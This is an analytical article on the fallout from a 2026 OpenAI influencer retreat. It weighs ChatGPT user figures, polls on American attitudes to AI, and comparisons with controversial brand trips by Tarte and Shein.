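OpenAI announced that it had more than 1 billion active users on 31 July, the day Marisa Chentakul posted her pictures from the resort, according to CP24's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the company had hoped to reach that number early in the year, but competition slowed its growth. Two months later, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

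The number of paying customers also grew. In early December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed a Bloomberg report that put it at more than 100 million. In February, OpenAI had claimed more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business users. If the December figure includes both groups, the number of paying users grew by about 70% in under ten months.

There was no visible exodus of users. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February. If the July figure also refers to weekly users, ChatGPT added roughly 20 million a month in the five months before the retreat and about 100 million a month in the two months after it.

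The user totals are far too coarse to show whether the retreat helped or harmed OpenAI. If every one of the 500,000 views of the critical clips came from a different ChatGPT user, and all of them quit, OpenAI would have lost 0.05% of a billion users. The totals also don't separate out ChatGPT Work, the product the guests were promoting. And they may be too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged in its own research that a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

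Market share would also be a misleading measure because ChatGPT's decline was well under way before the retreat. Its share of visits to AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Google's Gemini gained most of the share ChatGPT lost, and Claude rose from about 2% to nearly 9%. Anyone who found a further fall in August could easily blame the retreat for a trend that began before it.

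### The guests' followers and sponsors

The follower counts that SAN published in the first days of August would be a good baseline for measuring harm to the guests, but none of the news coverage compares them with later counts. Such a comparison would need care. For Grace McCarrick, a 1% loss on TikTok would be 1,460 people, and an account that size may gain or lose as many in a month for no obvious reason. A public argument can also attract new followers, some because they like the person and others because they want to watch the next argument.

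Muse by Clios argued that the damage to such influencers is severe because a loss of credibility "dismantles their entire brand". This reasoning is plausible for career advisers, but the piece is an opinion column and doesn't identify a guest whose business suffered.

The deleted posts are better evidence of harm. A guest who removed a video gave up the publicity she went to the resort to create, so she must have thought that leaving it up would hurt her more. The deletions show how these guests judged the harm in the first few days, when the comments were at their worst, but not whether it lasted. Others, including McCarrick, kept their posts up, so the guests were not all harmed equally.

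No report names a sponsor that dropped a guest. Some sponsors may have quietly decided against making an offer, and neither the influencer nor outsiders would know. Another AI company might be more inclined to hire a guest, since it now knows who is willing to take the criticism.

### What Americans think of AI

McCarrick wrote that people in the real world do not go around "screaming about water usage" and treated the hostility as something that happens online. The polls only partly support this view.

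Roser compared five 2026 surveys of randomly recruited respondents. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. The clearest result came from a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), in which 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a similar mood in a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute.

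| Pollster | Adults surveyed | Dates in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 | 19–23 March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Pew | 3,488 | 22–28 June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 | 24–28 September | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, about 25% right |
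| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 2,545 | 9–13 October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

The answers a poll offers affect its results. Pew included a middle option, which more than a third of people chose, and few were enthusiastic. Quinnipiac's question divided people more sharply. Still, it is hard to find a wording that gets a favorable answer from most people.

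Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result. In early October, 46% of its respondents viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Navigator has usually recruited people from panels that anyone can join, a method that Roser excluded. The question may also have affected the result, since someone can view AI favourably and still think that it is moving too fast.

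McCarrick was wrong to think that unease about AI is confined to the internet, but right that most people aren't furious about it. Only about one in six chose Ipsos's harshest answer. People also worry about things that hardly came up in the comments under her videos. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of respondents were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

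Many of the same people use the technology. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that about half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 44% of those surveyed used ChatGPT, 40% expected AI to harm society and 59% distrusted the companies to manage it responsibly. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) described a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans thought technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm.

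This combination makes reputational damage hard to detect. A person can think less of OpenAI after watching Lynch's video and still open ChatGPT an hour later to finish a report. The damage might show up elsewhere, such as when her county votes on a data centre.

None of these polls included a question about the retreat, and most of the rise in concern since 2021 came before it. A survey of the usual size would probably not have detected its effect. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so comparing one such poll from before the retreat with one from after could easily miss a change of up to about four points. Four points is about 11 million American adults, more than 20 times the number of views Cripps counted. News coverage reached more people than those two clips, but it would have had to be extraordinarily persuasive to move opinion that much.

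### Tarte's and Shein's trips

Earlier brand trips that caused an outcry offer another way to judge what this one might have cost, because more time has passed since.

In January 2023 the cosmetics company Tarte flew a large group of beauty influencers and their companions to Dubai in business class and put them up in luxury villas. Viewers objected to the extravagance at a time of high inflation and lay-offs, and speculated about who had paid for what. Maureen Kelly, Tarte's founder and chief executive, replied that Tarte invests in relationships, while other companies spend their marketing money on a Super Bowl commercial or a contract with a famous athlete. Kosé, the Japanese group that owns Tarte, later reported that the brand's sales rose in 2023, though a weak yen made the increase look larger.

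The best-known guest, Alix Earle, launched a podcast later that year and appeared in Super Bowl advertising in 2025. She was already quickly becoming famous when she went to Dubai, so her later success shows only that the criticism didn't stop her.

Tarte took influencers to Bora Bora in 2024. This time, Muse by Clios recalled, customers complained that the company was ignoring them while rewarding people with large followings, whether or not those people used its products. No public sales figure isolates the effect of either trip. But Tarte knew the results of the Dubai trip when it chose to run another, to a remote and expensive island, so it evidently did not think Dubai had been a disaster.

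Shein's tour in June 2023 drew more serious objections. The company showed six American influencers around a bright, modern facility in Guangzhou, and some told their followers that the workers seemed content. Critics cited suspicions of forced labour in Shein's cotton supply and an undercover British documentary from the previous year that had found very long working days at its suppliers. Shein defended the tour as an effort to be transparent and called the guests' comments authentic.

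Dani Carbonari, the guest who broke with Shein, first defended the visit and then said she should have done more research. She chose to give up the sponsor, but under heavy pressure. Public information doesn't show what happened to her income.

Shein's profit more than doubled in 2023, to over $2 billion, according to the *Financial Times*. The company failed to list its shares in New York, partly because of political opposition over forced labour, but members of Congress had raised that issue before the influencers flew to China.

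These cases suggest that a company can survive several weeks of ridicule without an obvious loss of sales. They are few, and people remember them because they were notorious, but they give reason to doubt headlines that treat an outcry as proof of commercial harm. OpenAI's case most resembles Tarte's in its luxury. Axios noted that the gap between rich and poor has left audiences irritated by displays of wealth, including flashy brand trips. Those audiences might have disliked OpenAI's cabins even if the company had sold cosmetics.

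Tarte is a poor comparison because hardly anyone thinks that concealer threatens their job or raises their electricity bill, so its critics could dislike the trip and still buy the make-up with a clear conscience. Shein is closer, because its critics objected to the business itself, but its customers had a strong reason to stay, since few competitors were as cheap. ChatGPT's users can switch to Gemini or Claude in a minute, as many did over the military agreement in February. Unlike a cosmetics company, OpenAI also needs permits and political goodwill for its data centres, so bad publicity could hurt it even if no subscribers left.

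Earle's followers enjoyed watching her live well, so a villa suited her image. A career adviser like McCarrick depends on seeming independent, so the Dubai trip is weak evidence that the retreat won't harm someone in that position. Carbonari's experience may be more relevant.

### From August to December

The next dispute about socialising with OpenAI involved the actress Gwyneth Paltrow, who had much less to lose. In August the newsletter Puck reported that she would host Sam Altman for a private, off-the-record dinner at her house in the Hamptons. After criticism online, she posted a joke invitation on Instagram on 20 August, according to *Gwyneth Paltrow Trolls Critics of Sam Altman Dinner* (Bryant, 2026). Her guest list included Shrek, Jessica Rabbit and M3gan, a murderous AI doll from a horror film, and she promised swordfish burritos.

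The joke neither confirmed nor denied the dinner, but it avoided McCarrick's mistake of calling critics hypocrites, which gave them another point to dispute. Paltrow risked little by being flippant, though, because her living doesn't depend on strangers trusting her opinion of office software. A private dinner is also harder to criticize than a brand trip, because its guests aren't there to advertise anything.

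OpenAI did not give up on influencers, but the West Coast retreat that Cripps mentioned remains unconfirmed. She wrote that if it goes ahead, OpenAI should take influencers to a business that already uses ChatGPT or show them the Ohio data centre. Visiting a business is a sensible idea, but a data centre tour will have to wait because SB Energy does not expect to open the first phase until 2028.

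OpenAI also advertised more modest events on its online forum that autumn, including a November talk on careers in infrastructure and a morning session in Miami on 3 December about AI as a tool for artistic connection. The Miami session lasted a little over two hours and was aimed more directly at creative workers than the retreat had been. These events don't prove that OpenAI changed its approach because of the criticism, since it can run talks and resort trips for different purposes.

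Other AI companies were already trying to predict this kind of reaction. Higgsfield, which makes AI video tools, told Axios that a team of ten studies the audiences of the influencers it works with and writes a different brief for each community. It also uses an internal dashboard to track social trends and estimate the risk of a backlash. Inc., as quoted by The Week, suggested that Anthropic had avoided trouble by holding smaller dinners and pop-ups at which Claude "remained the ostensible subject". That explanation is reasonable, but small dinners also produce fewer pictures to criticise.

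None of the main reports on the retreat names an influencer who refused an invitation. Lynch and Charlee Remitz condemned those who went, but the reports don't mention whether either was invited. Hank Green's August policy restricts how he uses AI in his videos but doesn't cover sponsorship. Taylor Lorenz came closest to refusing publicly when she responded to the Build American AI campaign's invitation by exposing it, but that was in the spring and the client was not OpenAI.
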